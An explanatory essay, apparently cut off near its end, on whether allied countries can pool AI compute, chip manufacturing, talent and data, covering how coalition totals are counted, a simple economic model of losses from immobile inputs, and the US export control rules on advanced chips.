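# Can allies pool their AI inputs? How compute, chip factories, talent, data and capital move between allied countries

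## What is counted when allies' AI inputs are added up?

AI inputs are the things needed to build or run an AI system: chips, the factories that make them, electricity and sites for data centres, skilled people, data, and capital. No country has plenty of all of them. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that the American company Nvidia leads the market in AI chips, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates their fabrication, and the Dutch company ASML is the only producer of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. People who compare the democracies with China therefore tend to simply add up an input across all members of an alliance, which gives a coalition total.

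Most of the figures concern compute, or computing capacity for AI, because chips are easier to observe and measure than data or algorithms. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses any chip as a multiple of one Nvidia H100. *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

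A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies use compute first to train a model and then to run it. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. Most customers have only remote access, meaning they use a model or a computer in another country over a network without receiving the weights or the hardware.

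The claim that the allies together far outweigh China is several years old. CSET (2021), a Georgetown University think tank on security and technology, described the United States and its allies as leading the semiconductor supply chain and China as lagging, and attributed 39% of the chain's total value to the American industry alone. Every measure below that covers both sides also puts the allies ahead. The dispute is over how much of that lead a coalition could use.

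A sum treats its units as fungible, which means that one unit can stand in for another of the same thing. Dollars in two American bank accounts are fungible. A chip in Osaka and a chip in Texas are fungible, for a coalition's purposes, only if somebody who needs computing in Texas can use the Osaka chip as if it were there. Lehdonvirta and his co-authors warn that people often talk about compute as a fungible commodity when it is nothing of the kind even inside one country, since a chip or system that excels at one task may do much worse at another. Borders add obstacles of their own:

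- An American chip in Japan may still need an American licence before it can move on, because a re-export control makes a country's licence requirement follow its technology abroad.
- An engineer can set off a licence requirement without leaving the building. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, and lawyers call this a deemed export.
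- Data localisation, a legal duty to store or process data inside a given territory, can keep a dataset at home.
- A data centre cannot move at all, and its replacement elsewhere has to wait out the time to power, which runs from approval of the site to running chips.

Where such obstacles exist, allies produce less from their inputs than one country would from the same inputs. The share of output they lose is the integration loss. It depends heavily on whether the inputs are complements, which are worth little without each other, or substitutes, which can replace each other.

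A total of allied AI inputs can mean at least four things, and readers need to know which one is meant before they can discount it. It can count the inputs located in allied territory, those that allied firms own, those that allied suppliers make, or those that a common project could use, such as a training run that several governments wanted to carry out together. Published comparisons easily shift between these meanings, partly because the first two sometimes give nearly the same number.

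### Where the chips are and who owns them

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and data on domestic production to estimate that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older estimate of location, gave the United States about 75% of the total performance in its dataset and China 15%. The 2026 estimate counted flows of chips and the 2025 one counted individual machines, so the difference between their figures is poor evidence of a trend.

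Epoch AI estimates who owns AI compute by starting from chip vendors' sales and assigning the chips to buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The location figure (72%) and the ownership figure (71%) are close only by coincidence. The location figure includes every chip on American soil, whoever owns it, while the ownership figure includes the five companies' chips in Europe and Asia and leaves out smaller American owners. Neither figure is a coalition total, but the location figure limits what one could be. If 72% of the compute is in the United States and 10% is in China, all other countries share about 18%, and that remainder includes the Gulf states, India and South-East Asia as well as Europe, Japan and South Korea.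 The allies' contribution to a total by location is therefore small compared with America's.

Epoch AI's ownership data leave out smuggled chips. It separately estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in China. Estimates that use trade data to locate chips can also depend on which country's customs records are used. Epoch AI found that China recorded 3.8 billion dollars of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only 0.6 billion dollars of matching exports.

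### Territory, provider and chip vendor

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, distinguishes three ways to count a country's compute. Compute can be counted by whether it is on the country's territory, by the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, or by the nationality of the vendors that supply the chips. The paper applies this scheme to nine public cloud providers, which rent out computing on demand and together have about 70% of the world market. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) and three European (Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud).

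The unit of the census is the cloud region, a cluster of large, interconnected data centres. The researchers found 225 of them, and 132 had AI chips, spread over 33 countries, ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives the split by the provider's nationality. Set side by side, the two counts look like this:

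| Cloud regions with AI chips | On its territory | Run by its firms, anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| Europe | 27 (EU only) | 6 |
| All other countries | 57 | none in the census |

American firms run at least 61 of these regions outside the United States, even if they also run every region inside it. Foreign firms run at least 21 of the European Union's 27 regions. A coalition of just the United States and the EU would have 53 of the 132 regions, or 40%, if regions are counted by territory, and 93, or 70%, if they are counted by provider. Counted by chipmaker, the coalition's share is higher still. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a graphic based on the Oxford work, puts the share of AI accelerators from American chipmakers above 95%. Adding Japan, Britain, South Korea and other friendly countries would raise the coalition's share by territory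 but not its share by provider, because the census includes no providers from those countries.

The scheme is better at showing who has a say over compute than how much compute there is. OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which describes the method, notes that it records which types of chip customers can get in each place, not how many chips are there. In the first Oxford census, from October 2023, China had more regions with AI chips than the United States (27 to 22), but eight of the American regions offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for training, and none of the Chinese ones did. The experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed also thought American regions probably held more chips of any given type. The later census still shows the two countries almost level by territory, at 26 and 22 regions, while Epoch AI's estimate by quantity puts the United States ahead by seven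 to one.

Governments' talk of "sovereign" compute has the same ambiguity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the word can mean a capability located in a country, or one that is both located there and domestically owned. The Oxford team found that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries met the stricter definition. Its census leaves out small local providers, which the team said may matter in their home markets.

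### Headquarters and factories

The gap between a firm's nationality and the place where it works is wider among the companies that supply the chipmakers. Cambridge researchers Liu and Turobov divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to data centre capacity. Their *AI supply chain country report* (2026) gives a country a "position" wherever one of its companies supplies an element or production or operation takes place on its soil. Switzerland has nine positions through companies headquartered there and one through activity on its territory. Vietnam has one through its companies and four through its territory, including one in chip assembly and testing.

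If a country has the same element both through its firms and on its territory, Liu and Turobov count it once in the country's combined total. This prevents double counting within a country but not across a coalition, because an element that a Swiss company produces in Germany can appear in both the Swiss and German profiles. The totals also count kinds of activity without weighting them, so nine Swiss positions could be worth more or less than one position elsewhere. Liu and Turobov stress that neither type of position, through firms or on territory, gives a government control by itself.

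The same gap appears in American chipmakers' purchases. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, these chipmakers spend roughly $27 billion a year on equipment and materials and buy 95% of these supplies from companies headquartered in the United States, Europe or Japan. But only 68% are manufactured or assembled in those places, according to *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026). If both percentages refer to total spending, about $7 billion of purchases a year count as allied by headquarters but are made elsewhere.

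Much of the 27-point gap may lie in countries that a broad coalition would include anyway. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints*, a study of the companies that make chipmaking machines, lists facilities of the Dutch firm ASM International in Singapore and South Korea, and of Japan's Hitachi High-Tech in Britain and Spain but also in China and Thailand. Some of the gap lies outside such a coalition, and a total by headquarters shows none of the resulting exposure to China. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers receive originates in China, Ruberry (2026) wrote in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*. China also has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking needs.

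The contrast is starker for finished chips. Companies headquartered in the United States sold $425 billion worth in 2025, or 53.4% of world sales, the highest American share since 1984, according to IPMI's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026). Yet factories in the United States make only about 10% of the world's semiconductors, according to Marketplace's *Semiconductor imports and exports have been rising all year* (2026). The first figure measures revenue and the second production, so one can't be subtracted from the other. Still, they show that most chip production is outside the United States, so whether allies can really pool an input matters far more for chip factories than for compute. Most AI compute is already in the United States, and a coalition would keep most of it even if it could not combine anything across borders.

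### What a common project could use

The fourth total, the inputs a common project could draw on, matters most for the argument about coalitions, but none of these censuses measures it.

The compute available to a joint project must be well below the ownership figure, because the owners are using their chips. Google divides its compute among its laboratory Google DeepMind, other internal work and outside cloud customers. Meta needs much of its compute to choose which posts and advertisements people see. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they train on and rent it from cloud companies, and Epoch AI counts rented compute under the company that owns it. There is no large idle reserve either. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, published in May 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls chip production a binding constraint on the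 growth of AI compute because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. A joint project would therefore have to outbid or displace existing users. Fewer chips may also be running than the data suggest, since Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when the vendor books the sale, and installation can take weeks or months more.

Some of the chips in allied hands serve non-allied users. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that in December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent struck a 1.2-billion-dollar deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and that a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, has been training AI systems on about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. Such rentals are generally legal under American export controls, subject to sanctions screening and limits on end use, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its smuggling estimates. The Tencent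 chips would count as allied whether they were classified by their American designer or their Japanese provider, even though Tencent has the use of them for the length of the contract.

These rentals also weaken the objection to coalition totals. If a company in Shanghai can train on chips in Indonesia, distance and borders alone do not stop people from using compute in another country. Remote access can make a foreign chip a fair substitute for a domestic one where the law allows it and the owner agrees to a price. The usable total therefore depends mainly on permissions and contracts, which hardware counts leave out, and an ally with few chips at home may be able to use many abroad.

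### One data centre in Ireland

An American cloud company might own a data centre near Dublin with 50,000 H100-equivalents. The size is invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. The 2023 Oxford census found three cloud regions in Ireland, two of them with AI chips. All three belonged to foreign firms, because the census covered only American and Chinese providers. Ireland is in the European Union but not NATO, so whether it counts as an ally depends on the alliance, and this example assumes it does.

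The 50,000 units are European by location, since they are in Ireland, but American by ownership. If an analyst takes the American number from a dataset of owners and the European number from a census of territory, the coalition total will count these units twice, as 100,000. A list of national strengths could also credit the same machines to the United States again for designing the chips, to Taiwan for making them and to the Netherlands for the lithography. Each entry would be correct, but adding the entries together would not give an amount of compute.

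A rough calculation shows how large this error could become. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American operators account for 48% of their value. It also cites an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity of all kinds is in the United States. If capacity is proportional to value, which is a rough assumption, American firms run 48% of the remaining 46%, or about 22% of the world's capacity, in other countries. Counting that share as American raises the US total to 76%. If the host countries count it too, the world total comes to 122%. The true overlap could be larger, since more than a third of the value in the dataset had no identifiable operator. However, not all the host countries are allies, and the data stop in 2024.

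The remedy is to pick one basis and apply it to every member. On either basis the Dublin centre then counts once.

The double entry reflects two real legal claims on the data centre. Ireland has one because the centre stands on its territory, and the United States has one because an American company owns it. The American claim already matters for data, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement compel American companies to hand over data they store anywhere, including Dublin, as the commentator ciphertalk recounts in *Sovereign Compute*. In June 2025 Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate hearing under oath that it could not guarantee that data stored in France would be beyond the reach of the American authorities. Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim is not enough for control, which also depends on each government's ability to enforce its rules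 and on whether the company cooperates. A joint project could get at most 50,000 units of compute from the Dublin chips, and it might need the consent of the Irish and American governments and the owner.

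## Why can the same inputs produce less when borders divide them?

If one of those consents were missing, the Dublin chips would still be used, but only with the researchers and data that could reach them. A coalition therefore loses only the difference between what an input produces where it is and what it could produce alongside the other members' inputs. A small economic model shows when that difference is large and when it is close to zero.

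### The model

Suppose that a country's AI output depends on two inputs, compute and talent (people who can do AI research). Let f(x) be the output from a bundle x of the two. Suppose also that f has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output, and that it is concave, meaning that the average of two bundles produces at least the average of their outputs.

Now let one ally hold bundle x and the other bundle y. Because of constant returns, the pooled bundle yields exactly twice what half of it would yield:

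f(x + y) = 2 f(½x + ½y)

The half-size bundle is the average of x and y, so by concavity it yields at least the average of f(x) and f(y). Doubling that gives

f(x + y) ≥ f(x) + f(y)

This function is superadditive, which means that pooled inputs never produce less than the same inputs divided between allies. Output is the same either way whenever both allies hold compute and talent in the same proportions, because pooling then increases the scale of production without changing the mix of inputs.

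Allies can produce more from the same inputs by swapping what they have plenty of for what they lack. A country with many chips and few researchers gains little from one more chip and a lot from one more researcher, so it and a country with the opposite shortage would both benefit from a swap. If a border blocks the swap, both produce less than they could. Allies with the same mix of inputs have nothing to swap, so they lose nothing when the border is closed. The coalitions that lose most from immobility are therefore the ones whose members specialise in different inputs. These coalitions also look strongest when their inputs are added up, because together the members have every input.

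### Two countries

Country A has 80 units of compute and 50 of talent. Country B has 10 of compute and 50 of talent. Together they have 90 of compute and 100 of talent. Their output depends on how far compute and talent can replace each other, and the table compares three rules for this.

| Rule for output | A alone | B alone | Sum | Pooled | Integration loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of compute × talent | 63.2 | 22.4 | 85.6 | 94.9 | 10% |
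| The scarcer input sets output | 50 | 10 | 60 | 90 | 33% |
| Perfect substitutes (half of compute + talent) | 65 | 30 | 95 | 95 | none |

Under the square-root rule, each input is worth less when the other is scarce, but a country can partly make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If the scarcer input alone sets output, any surplus of the other adds nothing. Then 40 of B's 50 researchers have no compute, and 30 units of A's compute have no researchers. If the inputs are perfect substitutes, a chip can replace a researcher in either country, so the border doesn't reduce output.

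Modest differences between allies' mixes of inputs reduce output very little. If A had 60 units of compute and B had 30, the loss under the square-root rule would be 1.4%. If A had all the compute and B had all the talent, neither could produce anything alone. Anyone arguing that immobile inputs cause a large loss therefore has to show that the allies' mixes are very different, as well as that rules keep inputs at home.

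The scarcer-input rule probably overstates the waste, because owners find other uses for an input that they can't use as planned. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI confined its Astra models to more secure computing environments. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it uses AI in its own research, reports that the compute allotted to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in the following week, but that about 85% of the freed compute went to other models. That happened inside one company, where nobody needed a licence to reassign a chip, and OpenAI did not measure how much less useful the replacement work was.

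### Who gains when an input moves

If 20 units of talent move from B to A, then under the square-root rule A's output rises from 63.2 to 74.8 and the coalition's from 85.6 to 92.1, which recovers about 70% of the loss. But B's output falls by more than a fifth, from 22.4 to 17.3, so its government may well resist. A gains 11.6 and could compensate B for the 5.1 it lost and still be better off. The move therefore needs a payment or some other favour in return, as well as an open border.

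How much B loses also depends on how well compute and researchers substitute for each other. If the scarcer input sets output, B loses nothing, because the 20 researchers who leave had no compute to work with at home, and the coalition's output rises from 60 to 80. If the two are perfect substitutes, B loses a third of its output and the coalition gains nothing. An ally therefore has the most reason to keep its researchers when the coalition would gain nothing from their move.

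Sending compute the other way would also work. If A shipped 35 units of compute to B, each country would have 45 compute and 50 talent, and the whole loss would disappear. This time A would resist, because its output would drop from 63.2 to 47.4.

In this model, borders cause no loss with two inputs if one of them can move freely, because it can go to wherever the other is until the proportions match everywhere. With more inputs, all but one have to be mobile. A coalition could leave its data centres or its chip factories where they are and lose nothing, as long as everything else could move to them. Two inputs stuck in different countries are a much more serious problem than a single immobile input.

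### When only the largest project counts

So far we have added the outputs of A and B together. That makes sense for many small AI applications, but much less for a frontier model, since two mediocre models don't make one frontier model. If the coalition needs a single project as capable as possible, and each country can run only its own, the best it can get is A's 63.2, a third less than the 94.9 of a pooled project. The loss is still about a third if the inputs are perfect substitutes (65 against 95). Two allies of equal size with identical input mixes, which lost nothing when outputs were added, now lose half.

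Some evidence suggests that size brings advantages of its own. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* summarises work by his team at the University of Chicago, which found that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a similar finding by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of a model's scale. A small ally that copied every published innovation would therefore get much less out of them than a large one.

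None of this gives a minimum size for a frontier project, so nobody can say whether a particular ally is large enough. The threshold would also matter less if small experiments predicted the results of large ones well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that a lab that can extrapolate from experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one at full scale. B could then use its ten units of compute to contribute useful research to A's project, if the two were willing to share results.

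Competition between companies, as well as borders, keeps projects small. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied frontier developers together probably used less than half. If 72% of AI compute is in the United States, OpenAI's share is at most about a fifth of the American stock. The American government could therefore make one project several times larger without using allies' chips, but it would have to overcome the competition between American firms. China's compute is also divided among companies. Full pooling is thus a demanding standard for a coalition, since no single country meets it, and a fair comparison with China would count the losses from division on both sides.

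### Other premises that could fail

Assuming constant returns may overstate what large projects produce. Researchers who work in parallel often duplicate each other's work, and growth models of AI research account for this by raising research effort to a power λ of at most one. With λ below one, doubling the effort less than doubles the progress. In the two-country example under the square-root rule, the separate efforts produce more progress in total than the pooled one once λ is below about 0.85. That would reverse the superadditivity result, but only if A and B made different discoveries and then shared them. If they worked on the same problems in secret, their discoveries would overlap and could not simply be added. Whitfill and Wu left estimating λ to future work.

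The model also uses the same f for both countries, which assumes they are equally good at turning chips and people into AI. If B's labs got only half as much from the same inputs, B alone would produce 11.2 instead of 22.4. Pooling everything under A's methods would still produce 94.9, so the loss from division would rise from 10% to 22%. Even allies with identical proportions of inputs would then lose something by staying divided. But if A can share its know-how without moving chips or people, this part of the loss is avoidable.

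Units of talent may not be interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If a few exceptional people matter that much, two countries with "50 units of talent" each may be very different, and the coalition's loss depends on where those few people live, which can't be determined from a headcount.

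Finally, nothing crosses the border in the model, not even finished AI services. Selling those services across borders might replace much of the movement of inputs.

### How far do compute and researchers replace each other?

The three rules in the table gave losses between zero and a third, so the loss depends largely on how easily one input can replace another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms increase their use of it relative to the other by σ%. The scarcer-input rule has σ = 0, the square-root rule has σ = 1, and perfect substitutes have an infinite σ. Inputs are called complements if σ is below one and substitutes if it is above one.

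Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using 27 yearly observations, from 2014 to 2024, of staff, wages, compute and compute prices at four AI developers: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the firms responded by raising compute per employee more than proportionally. This gave σ = 2.58, which suggested that compute and researchers were good substitutes.

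The paper then measured the compute input differently, as the number of near-frontier experiments a firm could afford. Frontier models had grown enormously, so testing an idea near frontier scale took more compute than before. Each such experiment had become more expensive relative to wages, yet firms spent a growing share of their money on experiments. With this measure, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that compute and labor are near-perfect complements.

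The two estimates have different weaknesses, which is a reason not to simply average them. The high one is sensitive to details, because using only data from 2020 onwards cut it to 1.49 and pricing compute another way cut it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call their robustness checks qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below one, which would make the inputs complements. The low estimate has a worse problem. The researchers had no yearly figures on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every firm in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, so the data can't show what a lab does when it can run more of them. They concede that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

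The low estimate is still more relevant for allies that aim at the same frontier in the same year. Each near-frontier experiment then takes the same amount of compute for both, so an ally with an eighth of the compute can run an eighth as many. An ally that settles for smaller models needs less compute for each experiment and can manage with a less balanced mix of inputs.

A very low σ faces a serious objection. Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examines whether a shortage of compute would stop AI systems from rapidly improving AI research. A commenter noted that over 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments had varied by about eight orders of magnitude, while the human labour in frontier research had varied by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard bottleneck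 long ago. Davidson found this persuasive against his simple version of the model, where he now thought σ should be above roughly 0.83, but less persuasive against a more realistic version.

Other researchers estimate each input's weight instead of σ. Under a generalised square-root rule, the weights equal the inputs' shares of spending if firms spend efficiently. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives compute a weight of about two thirds. Using that weight in the two-country example lowers the loss from 10% to 8%.

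Guesses about how much faster research staff would speed up AI progress can be turned into weights as well. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff working five times as fast would double the pace of progress. It puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at about eight times, and Anthropic's own estimate at about forty. If labour has a fixed weight, these figures put it at 0.43, 0.33 and 0.19. The experts disagree a great deal, but the loss in the example only ranges from 9% down to 6%. The value of σ makes far more difference, as the table shows for equal weights:

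| σ | Basis for the value | Loss in the two-country example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Estimate with near-frontier experiments, rounded up | 33% |
| 0.61 | Assumption for AI labour and human researchers | 15% |
| 0.83 | Lower limit suggested by the eight orders of magnitude | 12% |
| 0.89 | Estimate with a different compute price | 11% |
| 1 | Square-root rule | 10% |
| 2.58 | Estimate with raw compute | 4% |

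In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They think the best test would be for labs to give teams random amounts of staff and experimental compute, but this is expensive. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling either input alone did almost nothing and doubling both did a lot, the inputs would be strong complements, and allies that didn't pool them would lose a lot of output. For countries as different as A and B, a loss of 10% to 15% seems a reasonable guess on present evidence if total output is the sum of what each country produces, but the evidence doesn't rule out 4% or 33%.

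### When AI does the research

All these estimates describe a period when people did nearly all the research, but that has changed quickly. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an AI agent running) for every human workday. Before June, agents had logged fewer workdays than people. Cunningham and colleagues also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

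A country with spare compute can now turn some of it into research labour by running AI agents. Suppose that one unit of compute spent on agents does the work of four units of talent, and that experiments and labour still combine by the square-root rule. Country A would keep about 46 of its 80 units for experiments and run agents on the rest, raising its output from 63.2 to 92.5. B has too little compute even for its own researchers, so it would run no agents and its output would stay at 22.4. The two would produce 114.9 apart and 115.0 together, so the integration loss nearly vanishes. Moving 20 researchers from B to A would add only about 0.1.

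Tadepalli's model has the same feature. Once AI can do a large enough share of research tasks, human and AI labour add up, as perfect substitutes do. If an agent-workday were worth a human workday, which OpenAI's figure does not establish, the required share would be about 76% when there are 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Borders would then reduce a coalition's output very little, but mainly because an ally with many people but few chips would have little left to contribute.

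Below that share, the conclusion is nearly the opposite, because people still have to do the remaining tasks, and those tasks limit total output. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do half of all research tasks and σ is 0.61, even unlimited agents could raise research capacity only about sixfold. If σ is zero, they could only double it. The ceiling rises in proportion to the number of human researchers, so a country with plenty of agents would badly want B's researchers. Tadepalli took 0.61 from an earlier model of AI automation because no estimate of σ between AI and human researchers exists. The model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

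As of September 2026, people still seemed to be the scarce complement to the other inputs. OpenAI's staff set the research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. At Anthropic, human code review became the constraint as its model Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. If so, barriers to the movement of researchers will harm a coalition less over time, and the location of its chips will matter more.

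## On what terms can an ally obtain advanced chips?

An ally short of compute can buy chips, but the United States sets many of the terms. American export law covers a Japanese order for Nvidia chips even if the chips go straight from the factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Osaka.

### How American law follows a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, regulates many foreign-made goods as well as American ones. Its main tool for chips is the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a chip made in Taiwan falls under American law if it is powerful enough to count as an advanced computing chip and its makers used certain American software or technology, or factory equipment derived from such technology. Every leading chip factory depends on American machines, so the rule covers practically all advanced AI chips, including those that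 foreign companies design.

Whether a chip that falls under American law needs a licence depends on where it is going, who will own it and what they will do with it. At present, the sale of a TSMC-made Nvidia chip to a company in Osaka needs no licence. If that company resells the chip to a Singaporean firm, the re-export control applies and the sale needs American permission. A resale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Osaka needs permission too, although the chip never leaves Japan. According to the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), this last requirement dates from November 2023. The requirement covers every company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* that exporters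 therefore can't rely on a buyer's address.

Chip factories do much of the enforcement. When the bureau blacklisted two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries in 2023, foundries making their chips needed an American licence to deliver them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) now requires foundries and chip-packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they have approved grounds for treating it otherwise. An ally that designed its own AI chip and had it made in Taiwan would therefore still be subject to American export controls.

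### The Diffusion Rule of January 2025

Before 2025, the United States required chip licences mainly for China, other embargoed countries and some states, such as those in the Gulf, where it saw a risk of diversion. At the end of the Biden administration, the bureau published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the rule made the licence requirement worldwide. The rule exempted 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based in these places could buy chips for use there without a licence or a limit.

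Most other countries could each receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 790 million between 2025 and 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it operates on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards the national cap.

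A large cloud company from the United States or one of the 18 partners could bypass the national caps by obtaining a general authorisation to build data centres in capped countries. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing in the United States and the partners, and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

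The list of partners included ten of the European Union's 27 members. The 17 left out included Poland, Portugal, Austria, Greece, Czechia and the three Baltic states, most of which are also in NATO. Goods normally move freely inside the EU's single market, but a German company that sold AI servers to a Polish one would have used up part of Poland's allowance. One data centre the size of the hypothetical one in Dublin would have exhausted that allowance for three years.

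This would have limited Poland's ability to host data centres more than its access to computing, since a Polish laboratory could still have rented most of what it needed in Frankfurt. But it means a coalition's total chip count can be very misleading. An analyst adding up "European" chips in 2025 would have treated Europe as one pool when American law was about to divide it in two.

The division never took effect. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to a legal summary on JD Supra (2025). That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American allies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration promised a replacement, which arrived 18 months later. Until then, companies could not be sure which parts of the old rule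 still applied.

### The rule in force since November 2026

The replacement is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning the bureau put it into force before asking for comments. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and a control on exporting model weights. As Morrison Foerster point out, however, the foreign direct product rule keeps the worldwide reach that the Diffusion Rule gave it. The United States therefore still has authority over advanced chips worldwide.

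Advanced chip exports to the countries that needed licences before 2025 need them again. The rule adds Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt in these five countries if the seller meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

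Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, Canada, Australia and the EU's large members are on none of these lists, so their companies need no licence to install chips at home. Being a US ally does not guarantee licence-free access, however. Thailand is a treaty ally, and Brazil is formally a major non-NATO ally.

The two regimes treat the same buyers quite differently:

| Buyer and place of use | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Rule since November 2026 |
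|---|---|---|
| Japanese company in Japan | No licence, no cap | No licence |
| Polish company in Poland | Licence, up to a national cap of about 50,000 H100s | No licence |
| Singaporean company in Singapore | Licence, up to the same cap | Licence |
| Japanese company in Singapore | As above, or a company-wide authorisation | Licence |
| American company in Singapore | As above, or a company-wide authorisation | No licence, but reporting |

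Poland gains most from the change. A Japanese cloud company that wants to build in Singapore does worse than its American competitors, although the Diffusion Rule would have let both apply for the same authorisation. The new exemption will probably raise the already high American share of data centres in South-East Asia. If the coalition's compute is counted by owner, this shifts compute from the partners' totals to the American total.

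The rule's other main control concerns who uses the chips and applies in every country, including the closest allies. The bureau concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one abroad, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule restricts such rentals by requiring a licence from anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

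Twelve million sounds like a lot, but at 15,832 per chip it is only about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

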